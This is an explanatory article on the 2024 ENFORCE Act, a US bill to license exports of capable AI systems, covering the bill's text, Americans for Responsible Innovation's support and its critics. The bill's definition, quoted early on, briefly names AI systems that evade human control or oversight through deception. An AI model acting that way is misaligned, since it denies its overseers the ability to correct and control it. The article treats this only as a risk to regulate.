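# Americans for Responsible Innovation and the ENFORCE Act on AI export controls

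## What would the ENFORCE Act have allowed, and how did it pass committee?

The ENFORCE Act (H.R. 8315) was a 2024 bill in the US House of Representatives that never became law. It would have let the Commerce Department require a licence before an American company sent certain AI systems abroad, or before Americans helped anyone else build or run them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43-3 in May 2024, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy, backed it in a joint letter to congressional leaders that September.

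### Export controls and the gap the sponsors saw

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, restricts US trade in "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS draws its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and applies them through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it writes and can revise. Most American exports don't need a licence. Whether one is required depends on the item, the country, the buyer and the intended use. If one is required, the exporter applies to BIS, which can approve, refuse, or approve with conditions. Wilfully exporting without a required licence is a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison.

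Emailing a file to Shenzhen is an export, just as shipping goods there is. This matters for AI because the most valuable part of a model is a file containing its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, retrain it, and try to remove the developer's safeguards. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access or licences, while developers of open-weight models post them for anyone to download.

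Publicly posting software with no limits on further distribution also takes it outside export control under the EAR, except for some encryption software. BIS wrote this published-software exclusion itself.

The bill's sponsors argued that export controls had a gap. BIS could already stop a Chinese company from buying the most advanced American chips, or the tools for making them. But according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024), BIS had no "clear legal authority" over the AI systems that companies build with those chips. If so, a top American company could sell its most powerful system to China without applying for a licence.

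The law firm Fenwick, in *Bipartisan Group Introduces Legislation to Control Exports of AI Systems*, called the gap in BIS's authority a "perceived" one, noting that BIS could already identify and regulate emerging technologies under ECRA. BIS had controlled a few specific uses of AI software, but had not tried anything broad. In January 2020, it began to require licences for certain software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images. Not all supporters of the bill claimed that BIS was powerless. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race Against China*, described the bill as settling that BIS's authority extends to model weights, which is a more modest purpose than closing a loophole.

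### What the introduced text would have done

The version of the *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (2024) that Representative Michael McCaul introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives is only a few pages long, and almost all of it adds text to ECRA.

It starts with definitions. An "artificial intelligence system" is any software or hardware implementation of AI, including model weights and any other numerical parameters that go with it. The new powers would have applied to a smaller class, the "covered" AI system, and from the day of enactment an interim definition would have fixed what that meant. A system was covered if it showed a high level of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to US national security and foreign policy, such as by:

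- substantially lowering the barrier for experts or non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling offensive cyber operations by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, against a wide range of possible targets;
- permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

These are examples, so a similarly serious danger could also have qualified. The definition also covered a system that refused to discuss nerve agents if it had the underlying ability. That makes sense for model weights, since a buyer can retrain the model not to refuse. Even a system without the ability was covered if someone could foreseeably modify it to have the ability, or if the ability could reasonably be expected to appear, for example because the system resembled models in which it "emerged unexpectedly".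 The definition set no threshold of computing power and named no test, so a developer would have had to work out from this wording whether its model was covered.

The Secretary of Commerce would have had to replace the interim definition within 365 days by issuing regulations with a final one, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, and then update it as necessary. The bill gave little guidance beyond requiring the Secretary to consider "technical and non-technical factors", including those that would most effectively promote national security. The final definition did not have to resemble the interim one, so it could have dropped weapons, hacking and loss of control, and added other things.

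The bill would have let the President, who exercises export control powers through Commerce, control "the activities of United States persons, wherever located" that relate to specific covered AI systems. A US person means a citizen or permanent resident, a company organised under US law, or anyone in the United States. ECRA already contained a similar power for a short list of subjects, including nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military intelligence services. The bill would have added AI to that list, along with any "emerging and foundational technologies" that the government had identified as essential to national security under an existing ECRA procedure.

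Johnson, Galan and colleagues (2024), in *The ENFORCE Act*, note that the bill names no country but that its controls mirror the restrictions BIS aimed at China in 2022. Those restrictions covered Americans as well as American goods, so US citizens working in advanced Chinese chip plants had to stop or seek a licence.

The ENFORCE Act would have let the President require US persons to obtain a Commerce licence to export a covered system, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it to a new user or use within a foreign country. The President could also have required a licence for services relating to such a system and for "other activities" that may support its design, development, production, use or maintenance. These requirements could have applied to "items that are not subject to control" under the rest of the law, a phrase ECRA already uses for missiles and chemical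 weapons. A US person could therefore have needed a licence to deal in something that BIS does not otherwise regulate, such as a product made entirely abroad. Read literally, the phrase also covers software that the published-software exclusion exempts.

The bill's last section would have amended a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President block trade in a declared national emergency. IEEPA has an informational-materials exemption, which bars the President from using it against trade in publications, films, artworks and the like. The exemption does not protect exports that the government controls under certain sections of the Export Administration Act of 1979, which Congress has since repealed and replaced with ECRA. The bill would have replaced the outdated reference with "section 1754 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018". The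 House Foreign Affairs Committee presented this simply as an update, but the change was not quite housekeeping.

The change is larger than that for two reasons. Some of the old controls overrode the exemption only so far as they served nonproliferation or antiterrorism policy, and the new wording has no such condition. The bill also put its own AI licence power in section 1754. With some exceptions, ECRA forbids BIS to control anything that IEEPA exempts. So if model weights count as informational material, which is at least arguable, a developer could have claimed that BIS had no authority to control them. Under the amended wording, a licence requirement for a covered system would have been a section 1754 control and so would have overridden the exemption.

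All of these powers were discretionary. The bill required Commerce only to define a covered AI system. Every operative verb in the power over activities and the licence power is "may", and the committee's summary stressed that the bill gave BIS authority to act "without requiring BIS to do so". Passage alone would not have required any American company to obtain a new licence. The Foundation for American Innovation relied on this when it told readers that the Act itself imposed no new restrictions.

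That is accurate but less reassuring than it sounds, because the bill put few limits on how officials could use their discretion. It included no list of countries, no end date, and no duty to consult anyone outside government. ECRA also exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish draft rules for comment, and from the usual route by which companies challenge a rule in court. The House Foreign Affairs Committee thought this gave BIS the "flexibility" to write sensible controls that would not unnecessarily harm American innovation. Someone who trusted BIS less could conclude that the same provisions gave it almost unlimited power.

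### One lab and one Chinese customer

Suppose an American lab has a closed model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws and meets the interim definition. A technology firm in Shenzhen wants the model, and BIS has decided to use its new powers fully.

The firm might first offer to buy the weights, which is the case the sponsors had in mind. Sending the file would be an export of a covered AI system, so the lab would have to apply for a licence. BIS could refuse it or grant it with conditions, such as a ban on passing the weights on. Those conditions would matter because the bill's licence power binds only US persons. If the Shenzhen firm later gave the file to a nearby military institute, BIS would have to rely on the conditions or on its older rules about what foreigners may do with American goods.

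Or the firm might already have the weights, perhaps because someone stole them, and want the lab's engineers to help adapt the model to its own purposes. The engineers would export only their knowledge, but the power over activities would still cover them, because they are US persons supporting the development and use of a covered system. It would apply even if one of them resigned and moved to Shenzhen, since it covers US persons wherever they are. The committee's summary said that BIS could require American labs to run security checks before collaborating with labs linked to the Chinese military. It also said that without the bill, American researchers could work in Chinese labs on systems capable of producing bioweapons "with no way for BIS to respond". That second claim is overstated, because ECRA already covered Americans' activities relating to biological weapons and foreign military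 intelligence. The gap was wider for ordinary commercial help with a general-purpose model, where neither of those categories obviously applies.

Finally, the firm might only want an account that lets it query the model over the internet while the model runs on the lab's servers in America. It is unclear whether the bill covers this. BIS said in an advisory opinion of January 2009 that selling computing power over a network is not in itself an export, since the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the customer. On that view, the firm's access would not require an export licence, because the weights stay on the lab's servers. But the bill also covers activities that support the "use" or "operation" of a covered system, and services relating to it, and renting out a model by the query is naturally described as such a service. BIS could probably have required a licence on that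 basis. It is less clear that the sponsors intended this, because their published examples are about selling systems and lending expertise.

A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 8152), explicitly dealt with remote access. The joint letter that ARI signed also supported it. The American Action Forum, in *AI Export Controls*, described that bill as a limit on cloud access to advanced chips, and the ENFORCE Act as its companion for the AI systems themselves. The Shenzhen firm's account falls somewhere between the two, because the firm is renting a model and only indirectly the chips it runs on.

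### From introduction to the 43-3 vote

McCaul, a Texas Republican who chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the bill on 8 May 2024. The other original sponsors were John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chaired the House select committee on competition with China; Raja Krishnamoorthi, that committee's senior Democrat; and Susan Wild, a Pennsylvania Democrat. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced the bill in a press release titled *Bipartisan Coalition Introduces Monumental Bill Giving Admin Authority to Export Control*. Eight Republicans and four Democrats eventually sponsored it, according to LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024).

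Two days after the bill's introduction, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Full Committee Markup Notice* (2024) listed H.R. 8315 first among fifteen measures for a markup on 16 May. A markup is the meeting at which a committee debates a bill, amends it and votes on it. The bill was then dropped from the agenda. The committee's *Chairman McCaul Announces HFAC Markup on Various Measures* (2024), dated 14 May, still includes it among the fifteen measures in the opening summary, but the full list below has only fourteen and omits H.R. 8315. Someone seems to have removed the bill late and forgotten to update the summary. The committee's page for the meeting, *HFAC Markup on Various Measures*, also omits it. The committee did approve the remote access bill on 16 May, without amendment, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2024).

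None of the committee's notices gives a reason for the delay, which was short. On 17 May, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Full Committee Markup Notice* (2024) listed the bill again, for 22 May, alongside a bill on arms sales to Israel and a resolution on Afghanistan. The committee amended the bill at that meeting before approving it. That would be consistent with a week of private redrafting, but this is a guess.

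The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024) records McCaul's speech at the markup, which was mostly about China. McCaul compared AI to the Manhattan Project and told members that it would decide whether America stayed the leading superpower or lost that place to China. BIS had just revoked licences under which Intel and Qualcomm sold chips to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and McCaul praised that as overdue. But BIS lacked clear authority to control the export of AI systems, which McCaul called a dangerous loophole. He also cited "a recent industry poll" in which 64 percent of respondents supported the bill's key provisions, but he didn't name the pollster or give the questions, so the figure is very weak evidence of support.

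In his speech, McCaul told the committee that BIS would be able to write suitable rules for closed models without holding back American innovation "or affecting open-source models". The bill as introduced did not distinguish between open and closed models. It defined the systems it covered by what they can do and did not mention how developers distribute them. The American Civil Liberties Union, or ACLU (2024), and allied groups had written to the committee that week with the opposite reading, that Commerce could in effect ban the online publication of AI systems. McCaul's statement was wrong as a description of the bill introduced two weeks earlier, though he may have been describing an intention or an amendment.

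The committee voted 43-3 in favour. The vote sent the bill to the full House, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The committee's release gives the tally but no names, and the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2024) for 22 May records only that members ordered the bill reported, as amended. Neither source identifies the three opponents or explains their objections. With so few votes against, many Democrats as well as Republicans must have voted in favour, so the sponsors' claim of broad bipartisan support was fair.

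### The June version

The House Armed Services Committee approved the defence bill on the same day that the Foreign Affairs Committee approved the ENFORCE Act. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so members try to attach smaller bills to it. In June 2024 McCaul offered a revised ENFORCE Act as an amendment to the defence bill, but the amendment did not become law.

The revised version kept the basic design but added some procedural limits. Its powers would have expired after five years, whereas those in the introduced text had no end date. Commerce would have had to notify Congress and consult industry and academia, where the introduced text had mentioned only other government departments. These were real concessions, given how free ECRA leaves BIS to write rules without consulting anyone. But they would have affected how BIS used the powers, and for how long, much more than which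 AI systems it could cover.

The June version also dropped the IEEPA amendment and instead rewrote an exception in ECRA. This was a narrower change, because IEEPA governs more than export controls, including most American sanctions, and amending its informational-materials exemption could have had effects far beyond AI. The switch did not necessarily make much difference to the owner of a covered model. IEEPA's exemption limits BIS only because ECRA incorporates it, so amending either statute could remove that limit.

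It is hard to tell how much of this the committee had already adopted on 22 May. The committee approved an amended bill, but the latest text on LegiScan is the introduced version, and the bill's history there stops at the vote. The June text is probably close to what the 43 members voted for, since McCaul wrote both versions and they are only weeks apart. But he may have added the sunset and the consultation after the vote to win over the rest of the House.

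## Why did Americans for Responsible Innovation support the bill?

ARI wanted BIS to be able to control exports of AI models before those models became useful to the Chinese military. The main evidence of its support is the September 2024 joint letter. ARI said little else about the bill in public.

### The organisation and its funders

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded ARI in late 2023. Carson is its president. ARI is a 501(c)(4), a type of American nonprofit that can lobby without the limits that apply to charities. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* states that the group takes no money from for-profit corporations or from outside the United States, and that it operates independently of its donors. (The donors on the same page include Carson and Gastfriend.)

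One of Americans for Responsible Innovation's institutional donors is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* records a recommended grant of $3 million over two years, as part of its work on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Under the same heading, its *Foundation for American Innovation Exit Grant* records $423,500 for the think tank that employed two of the letter's other signatories. So at least three of the six signatories worked for groups with a common funder.

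That doesn't show that the funder was involved in the letter, which is mostly about China. The bill's definition included systems that evade human control, a central worry of people who fund AI safety, but the signatories never mentioned this risk. They wrote about bioweapons, hacking and the People's Liberation Army, perhaps because they thought congressional leaders would find those topics more persuasive.

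### What ARI did for the bill

The Foundation for American Innovation's joint letter, *Coalition Letter* (2024), is dated 18 September 2024, four months after the committee vote. It went to the leaders of both parties in both chambers: Mike Johnson, Hakeem Jeffries, Chuck Schumer and Mitch McConnell. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act the week before, during a series of votes on China that Republicans called "China Week". The signatories asked the House to pass the ENFORCE Act next and the Senate to pass both.

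Satya Thallam, a senior vice president, signed for ARI. The other signatories were Evan Swarztrauber and Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, Ziven Havens of the Bull Moose Project, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, and Geoffrey Cain of the National Security Institute. They signed with their job titles, but the text is written on behalf of "the undersigned organizations", so it can fairly be treated as ARI's position.

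ARI also gave the bill a brief, separate endorsement. In *ARI Recognizes 2024 Responsible AI Champions*, MacKenzie (2024) announced an award for McCaul and three other members of Congress and praised the ENFORCE Act for giving BIS the flexibility to write controls on "closed AI systems", though the bill as introduced was not limited to those.

The bill does not seem to have been one of ARI's top priorities, however. After the November election, ARI listed twelve AI bills for Congress to pass by the end of the year. According to *The Lame Duck Dozen* (MacKenzie, 2024), every bill on the list had cleared committee, had sponsors from both parties and would cost under $50 million. The list included the Remote Access Security Act but not the ENFORCE Act, which met at least the first two conditions. ARI's other senior vice president, Doug Calidas, said that the twelve "should be layups", so ARI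 may have left out the ENFORCE Act because it thought the bill would be too hard to pass in the time left.

Lobbying records don't show how hard ARI pushed for the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) disclosed spending $230,000 on lobbying from July to September 2024, with Thallam and Calidas as its lobbyists. Thallam had worked at the White House budget office and as chief economist of the Senate homeland security committee. The filing describes most of the work as "responsible governance" of AI and other technologies, a phrase so broad that it may or may not cover the ENFORCE Act. The only legislation it identifies is the annual spending bill that funds the Commerce Department, and therefore BIS.

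### Chips, cloud access and ByteDance

The signatories argued that the chip controls had worked, but that Chinese buyers could still get advanced chips and models in other ways. That August, the Foundation for American Innovation had made the related point that a frontier model would soon cost billions of dollars to produce and almost nothing to move across a border. A Chinese firm that can buy the finished model doesn't need the thousands of restricted chips used to train it, though it still needs some to run it.

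There was good evidence of a gap in US export rules. In August 2024, Reuters reviewed more than 50 Chinese tender documents and found that at least 11 Chinese entities had sought restricted American technology or cloud services without breaking those rules, according to VOA's *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*. Shenzhen University, for example, had spent about $28,000 on access to servers with banned Nvidia chips. Sichuan University had ordered 40 million tokens, the units of text by which providers bill, to use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud.

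But these buyers were renting chips or paying to query a model, while the signatories described the ENFORCE Act as a way to stop American firms "selling or licensing" models to adversaries. The signatories gave no example of an American company handing its weights to a Chinese one. Most of their evidence is therefore a stronger argument for the Remote Access Security Act than for the ENFORCE Act.

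Their one named example of a firm that had gained from American models was ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In December 2023, The Verge reported that ByteDance was secretly using OpenAI's models to help train its own. TechNode's *OpenAI suspends ByteDance's access to ChatGPT after it reportedly violates usage terms* (2023) adds that most of this use ran through Microsoft's cloud. ByteDance admitted using some GPT-generated data but denied building a rival service with it. Jiang (2023), in *TikTok owner ByteDance says use of OpenAI technology in compliance*, quotes the company as saying that a few engineers had used OpenAI's service on an experimental model not meant for release, and had stopped in April 2023. OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account, although it called the use minimal.

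The ByteDance example is a weak argument for this particular bill. ByteDance had bought a model's outputs but never held its weights, and it is unclear whether the bill covered that kind of access. The signatories also conceded that the models in question might not yet have been dangerous.

The broader worry has held up much better. Chinese developers went on to train models on other models' outputs, a technique called distillation, at a much larger scale. CyberScoop reported that in September 2026 three US security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. Researchers linked to the Chinese military have also used it widely, according to a Reuters review of their papers republished by MyJoyOnline. The practice had begun by about the time of the joint letter. Just Security notes that in 2024 Microsoft's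 security researchers saw people allegedly tied to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service.

The signatories were right that Chinese firms were learning from American models. But requiring a licence to sell weights would not have stopped them, because distillation needs only an account and many queries. BIS would have had to use the bill's vaguer power over services, and then find out who was behind each account. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, doubted that controls on closed models would gain America much even in the simpler case. He argued in Axios' *Inside the AI export controls debate* (2024) that tracking where the software goes would be too difficult.

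The signatories also wrote that chip controls had been effective in "hobbling" China's AI industry. That now looks too strong, although distillation may explain part of the industry's progress and Chinese developers might have done better still with unlimited chips. In 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which DW described as rivalling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks.

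### The forecast about dangerous models

The signatories wrote that researchers expected models with "powerful dual-use capabilities" in the coming years, and gave bioweapon design and offensive hacking as examples. They argued that Congress should therefore give BIS the power early, though they did not claim that the models of 2024 were dangerous.

Four months earlier, the ACLU and its allies had told the House committee that they knew of no evidence beyond "speculative supposition" that AI appreciably increased such risks. The two letters agreed more about the facts of 2024 than their wording suggests. They disagreed mainly about whether a forecast is enough to justify the power. To someone who sees publishing a model as speech, a forecast is a poor reason to let officials restrict it. The signatories who supported the bill were thinking about an export that nobody can reverse. Once a Chinese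 firm has the weights, a law passed the following year won't get them back.

The forecast about hacking soon proved right. Evaluations in 2026 found that leading American models could break into simulated company networks without human help, which comes close to the bill's wording about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically. It is harder to tell how far the bioweapons forecast has come true, because testers can't ask a model to help someone build a pathogen and see whether it works. They have to rely on indirect measures, such as how well the model answers laboratory questions.

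The forecast's success gives the bill only limited support. Export controls are most useful when the other country can't make the product itself, and by 2026 Chinese models could also contribute meaningfully to cyberattacks. Refusing a licence for an American model would still have denied a Chinese buyer the best system available, but perhaps only for months. The bill's value depended both on how capable American models would become, which the signatories predicted, and on how long China would take to catch up, which they did not discuss.

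### Satellites and solar panels

The signatories disputed the claim that controls would weaken American companies. They argued that America leads in satellites and advanced AI chips, which it controls fairly strictly. By contrast, they said, it sold solar and electric vehicle technology to China with little or no restriction, and Chinese firms ended up with the designs and the market.

This is the weakest argument in the letter. It rests on four industries that the signatories picked, and the causation could easily run the other way. Governments tend to control a technology because their own firms lead in it and because armies want it. American AI chip designers, for example, were already well ahead when the broad controls on sales to China began in October 2022, so less than two years of controls can't explain their lead.

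Satellites are an awkward example for the signatories. In 1999 the United States began regulating commercial satellites as munitions. American manufacturers complained for years that they were losing foreign customers, and a European competitor marketed satellites with no controlled American parts. Congress later allowed the government to relax the rules. At most, the industry's history shows that a country can keep its lead despite strict controls.

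The signatories themselves offered a rival explanation for the solar and electric vehicle cases, which is that China subsidised its manufacturers so that they could sell at a loss. Export controls might have slowed the transfer of some designs, but they would not have stopped the subsidies or lowered American factories' costs.

Export controls can also reduce the sales that pay for an industry's research. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* makes this case against a later bill on chip exports, arguing that further limits would hurt American chipmakers without helping national security. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that controls on AI models would have helped American developers, though it doesn't prove that they would have hurt them.

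### Case-by-case judgment and the staff to do it

The signatories trusted BIS to use the new power carefully. They argued that because BIS already handled technology related to weapons of mass destruction, it could judge AI systems "on a case-by-case basis" instead of issuing "blanket controls".

BIS does have that experience, but nothing in the introduced bill required it to work that way, and its record on AI chips doesn't suggest that it always would. ARI itself had praised BIS that June for "industry-wide export restrictions on semiconductors". The American Action Forum accepted that the two bills would probably limit adversaries' access to American AI, but it wanted lawmakers to write well-defined criteria into the controls, which would have been a firmer safeguard than trusting the agency.

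ARI's Carson objected when the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's newest models. MacKenzie's *Trump Admin Blocks Anthropic's Latest AI Model* reports him saying that the decision failed the test of a "clear, rules-based process". He still thought the government must be able to block a model in extraordinary situations.

Judging cases one at a time also takes staff. On 19 June 2024, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee and its Commerce subcommittee, asking them to give BIS the extra $31.4 million it had requested for the coming year. BIS was issuing 40,000 licences a year, twice as many as in 2012, while its budget, adjusted for inflation, had stayed roughly flat since 2010.

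In *Bolstering National Security Via an Empowered Export Control Agency*, written for ARI, Robusto (2024) explained what a larger BIS budget would pay for. BIS managed licence applications and investigations on software from 2006 and 2008, which by its own account had "significant cybersecurity vulnerabilities". It also needed experts to help stop adversaries from training dangerous models on American cloud services, and permanent funding for export control officers in Taiwan and Finland, whose posts depended on temporary money from a Ukraine spending package. House appropriators' draft bill instead cut BIS by $4.3 million, or 2.3 percent, which implies a budget of about $187 million. The increase ARI wanted was about a sixth of that budget.

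The funding request makes ARI's support for the ENFORCE Act more credible, because a group that only wanted to look tough on China could have backed the new powers without seeking more money. But ARI's June letter did not mention the bill, which had cleared committee four weeks before, or list licensing AI models among the uses for the money. The September letter asked for the new powers but did not mention funding. Even with the full $31.4 million, BIS would have needed more staff who could test a model, decide whether it was covered and judge what a particular buyer might do with it. Without them, BIS might have left the power unused or written the kind of blanket rule that the signatories said it would avoid.

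## Why did open-source, civil liberties and software groups object, and how were they answered?

The bill's critics trusted BIS less than ARI did, but few of them asked Congress to reject the bill. On 21 May 2024, the day before the committee voted, the ACLU and three allies (the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and New America's Open Technology Institute) asked for added language to protect published models. The American Action Forum wanted a narrower definition. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group with nearly 400 members, opposed the bill outright. In *Markup of H.R. 8315, the ENFORCE Act* (2024), SIIA's head of public policy, Paul Lekas, urged the committee not to advance it.

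The companies and investors behind open-weight models were mostly quiet about the bill. Neither Meta, whose Llama models were the best-known American ones, nor the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz seems to have taken a public position on it. Mozilla had defended open models in joint comments to the Commerce Department that March, before the bill existed. All three later signed a general letter defending open-weight models, along with Microsoft, Hugging Face and others (AI News, 2026). The signatories argued that openness allows "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" (Microsoft, 2026). The ACLU had made a similar argument, but the letter came two years too late to count as a position on the ENFORCE Act.

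### Whether posting a model would need a licence

The ACLU and its allies reasoned that posting a model online is an export, because anyone in the world can download it. A licence requirement for China alone could then stop developers from posting models at all, because they can't reliably keep a public file out of China. The groups therefore warned that Commerce could "effectively ban" online publication. They valued publication partly because outside researchers use released models to check for discrimination, and partly because openly shared tools such as PyTorch had driven much AI research.

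The groups knew about the exclusion for published software but doubted it would cover every model people call open. Some developers release a model for research only, some prohibit harmful uses, and some offer it only through an API, which lets users query a model running on the developer's servers.

This worry is stronger for some releases than for others. A release whose licence forbids weapons work but lets anyone pass the file on may well qualify for the exclusion, which concerns sharing, not use. A research-only release probably doesn't qualify, since recipients can't share it freely. An API gives the customer no software, so it raises the separate question of whether access is an export.

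ARI and the other signatories of the Foundation for American Innovation's joint letter called the open-source concern "unfounded". They replied that BIS already exempts open-source technology and does not treat publication as an export. That was a broadly accurate description of the rules in September 2024, but a weak reply to the ACLU, because BIS wrote the exclusion and can rewrite it. When Commerce took over control of encryption software in 1996, it refused to apply the exclusion to that software, even to programs already on the internet. The ENFORCE Act's reach over items "not subject to control" could also have overridden the exclusion, and the June 2024 version added no protection for published models.

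The signatories also made their reply less clear by writing that "distinguishing between publicly available and certain licensed advanced open-source models" would strike the right balance. The phrase is hard to interpret, but it seems to mean that BIS could control open models released under restrictive licences, which were the models the ACLU was worried about.

They also argued that nobody would specialise an open-source system for something like designing bioweapons or hypersonic missiles. But the bill did not require specialisation, and it also covered models that someone could foreseeably modify to be dangerous. Open-weight models are the easiest to modify because anyone can download the weights. The signatories themselves forecast that general models would become dangerous as they improved, and they gave no reason why this would be true only of closed models.

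#### The change to IEEPA

Developers of open models had one protection that BIS could not remove by itself, IEEPA's informational-materials exemption. The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* says the exemption applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission". A Treasury sanctions rule, *OFAC 31 CFR 536.306*, lists controlled software "that is not publicly available" among the exports outside the exemption, which implies that the exemption can cover public software. Developers of open models therefore had the most to lose if the bill overrode it.

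When the sponsors announced the bill, Reuters' *US lawmakers unveil bill to make it easier to restrict exports* reported that it would remove "roadblocks" in IEEPA to regulating open-source AI. BIS could still have left open-source models unrestricted, as McCaul assured his committee two weeks later, but the bill would have made it easier to restrict them.

The sponsors had a legitimate reason to amend IEEPA. *OFAC IEEPA ECRA*, a commentary on sanctions law, notes that the repeal of the old export control statute may have changed the exemption's scope. Without an update, the developer of a closed model could argue that its weights were now exempt as well. The sponsors could have fixed that by restoring the old limits for software that isn't public, but they chose wording that also covered public software.

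McCaul's own later remarks fit badly with his assurance. On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a Llama model. McCaul responded that the ENFORCE Act was necessary to "keep American AI out of China's hands", according to Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*. Meta had put Llama's weights where anyone could get them, so the Act could have helped only by restricting open models. (It probably wouldn't have covered this one anyway, since the model dated from early 2023 and was not very capable.)

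A defence of the bill in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, is also inconsistent. It lists the free availability of Llama's weights in China among the loopholes the Act would close, but later calls fears for open-source AI unwarranted because BIS's own rules prohibit controls on open-source software. If BIS kept those rules, the Llama loophole would stay open.

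Supporters had better evidence for their prediction that BIS would leave open models alone for the time being. In July 2024, another Commerce agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, concluded that "current evidence is not sufficient" to restrict open-weight models (Fortune, 2024). But the agency also told officials to be ready to act if the risks grew, so an open-source developer could reasonably want more than a prediction about what the department would do.

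The ACLU and its allies had suggested an easy compromise. Congress could add a line to the bill, or just to the committee's report on it, directing BIS to make sure that the published-software exclusion covered open AI systems. If the bill's supporters had wanted to control only closed models, they could have accepted this and given up little. They could reasonably have refused on the grounds that an open release of a truly dangerous model would be even harder to undo than a sale to one Chinese company. But the joint letter's signatories didn't argue this. They told open-source developers that they had nothing to fear, and on that point the ACLU had the stronger argument.

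### Free speech and the breadth of the definition

The ACLU and its allies also objected on First Amendment grounds, relying on *Junger v. Daley*, a case about the old encryption controls. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for a course, and the Commerce Department told him he needed a licence. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas" about programming. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the controls were constitutional, so the decision helps developers bring a First Amendment challenge but doesn't guarantee that they would succeed.

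It is also uncertain whether the decision extends to weights. Programmers read and write source code, but weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read to learn what the developer was thinking. A footnote in the ACLU's letter acknowledges the dispute and quotes the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's view that weights "function solely as machine-readable instructions". The ACLU answered that the bill covered the entire model, including its source code.

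That reading of the bill is correct, but it might not have helped much in practice. BIS could have required licences for the weights but not the code. The code that runs a model is often public already, and it is of little use to a foreign buyer without the weights. The courts would then have had to decide whether weights are speech, and the ACLU's precedent is least helpful on that question.

The ACLU argued that if a court treated a published model as speech, the government would need evidence that the risks were real and a rule narrowly tailored to them. The legal standard may be less demanding than the ACLU's letter suggests, because the letter's phrase "speculative supposition" comes from one justice's partly dissenting opinion in a case about nude dancing. The 2026 evaluations of AI hacking would also make the government's job easier now. But it would still have to show what researchers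 call a particular open model's marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to that from closed models, foreign models and ordinary search engines.

The objectors' stronger argument was that the bill was not narrowly tailored. Courts have upheld limits on exporting technical data about weapons, but those rules cover information "required" to design, make or operate a munition. The ENFORCE Act's definition was much looser, because the dangers it listed were only examples.

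The supporters didn't address the First Amendment in the joint letter or in their articles for City Journal and the Foundation for American Innovation, but they did defend the bill's definition. The Foundation for American Innovation said that the bill covered "only the most advanced" dual-use systems and that the definition would help keep controls narrowly targeted. City Journal stressed that a system had to pose a serious risk to national security. That requirement excludes most software, but nothing in the bill limited it to the most advanced systems. Capabilities that only the best models have tend to reach much cheaper ones a few years later, and the definition would have covered those cheaper models too.

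The American Action Forum feared that the bill could even cover facial recognition, which airports and shops use for security and armies use to identify targets. That seems unlikely for a shop's software, but more plausible for a system built for mass surveillance. Alondra Nelson, a former White House official who worked on President Biden's AI policy, told Axios that separating national security uses of AI from other uses would become increasingly difficult. To address this difficulty, the American Action Forum suggested restricting the underlying models while letting companies sell finished applications abroad. That would have protected many ordinary exporters without giving up the sponsors' main aim.

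### Competitiveness and licensing

SIIA accepted that the bill was permissive and that its sponsors had a reasonable aim. It mainly objected that licensing would delay the release of American models, giving an opening to foreign companies that faced fewer rules. Other governments would then favour their own developers, and the United States would lose influence over how the world governs AI.

How accurate SIIA's prediction was depends on what BIS would have required. If BIS had required a licence only for sending closed weights to China, few American releases would have been slower. A requirement covering most countries, or open models, would have been a serious burden. The bill allowed all of these requirements, so SIIA's prediction was too confident, but its members could not rule out the burdensome ones.

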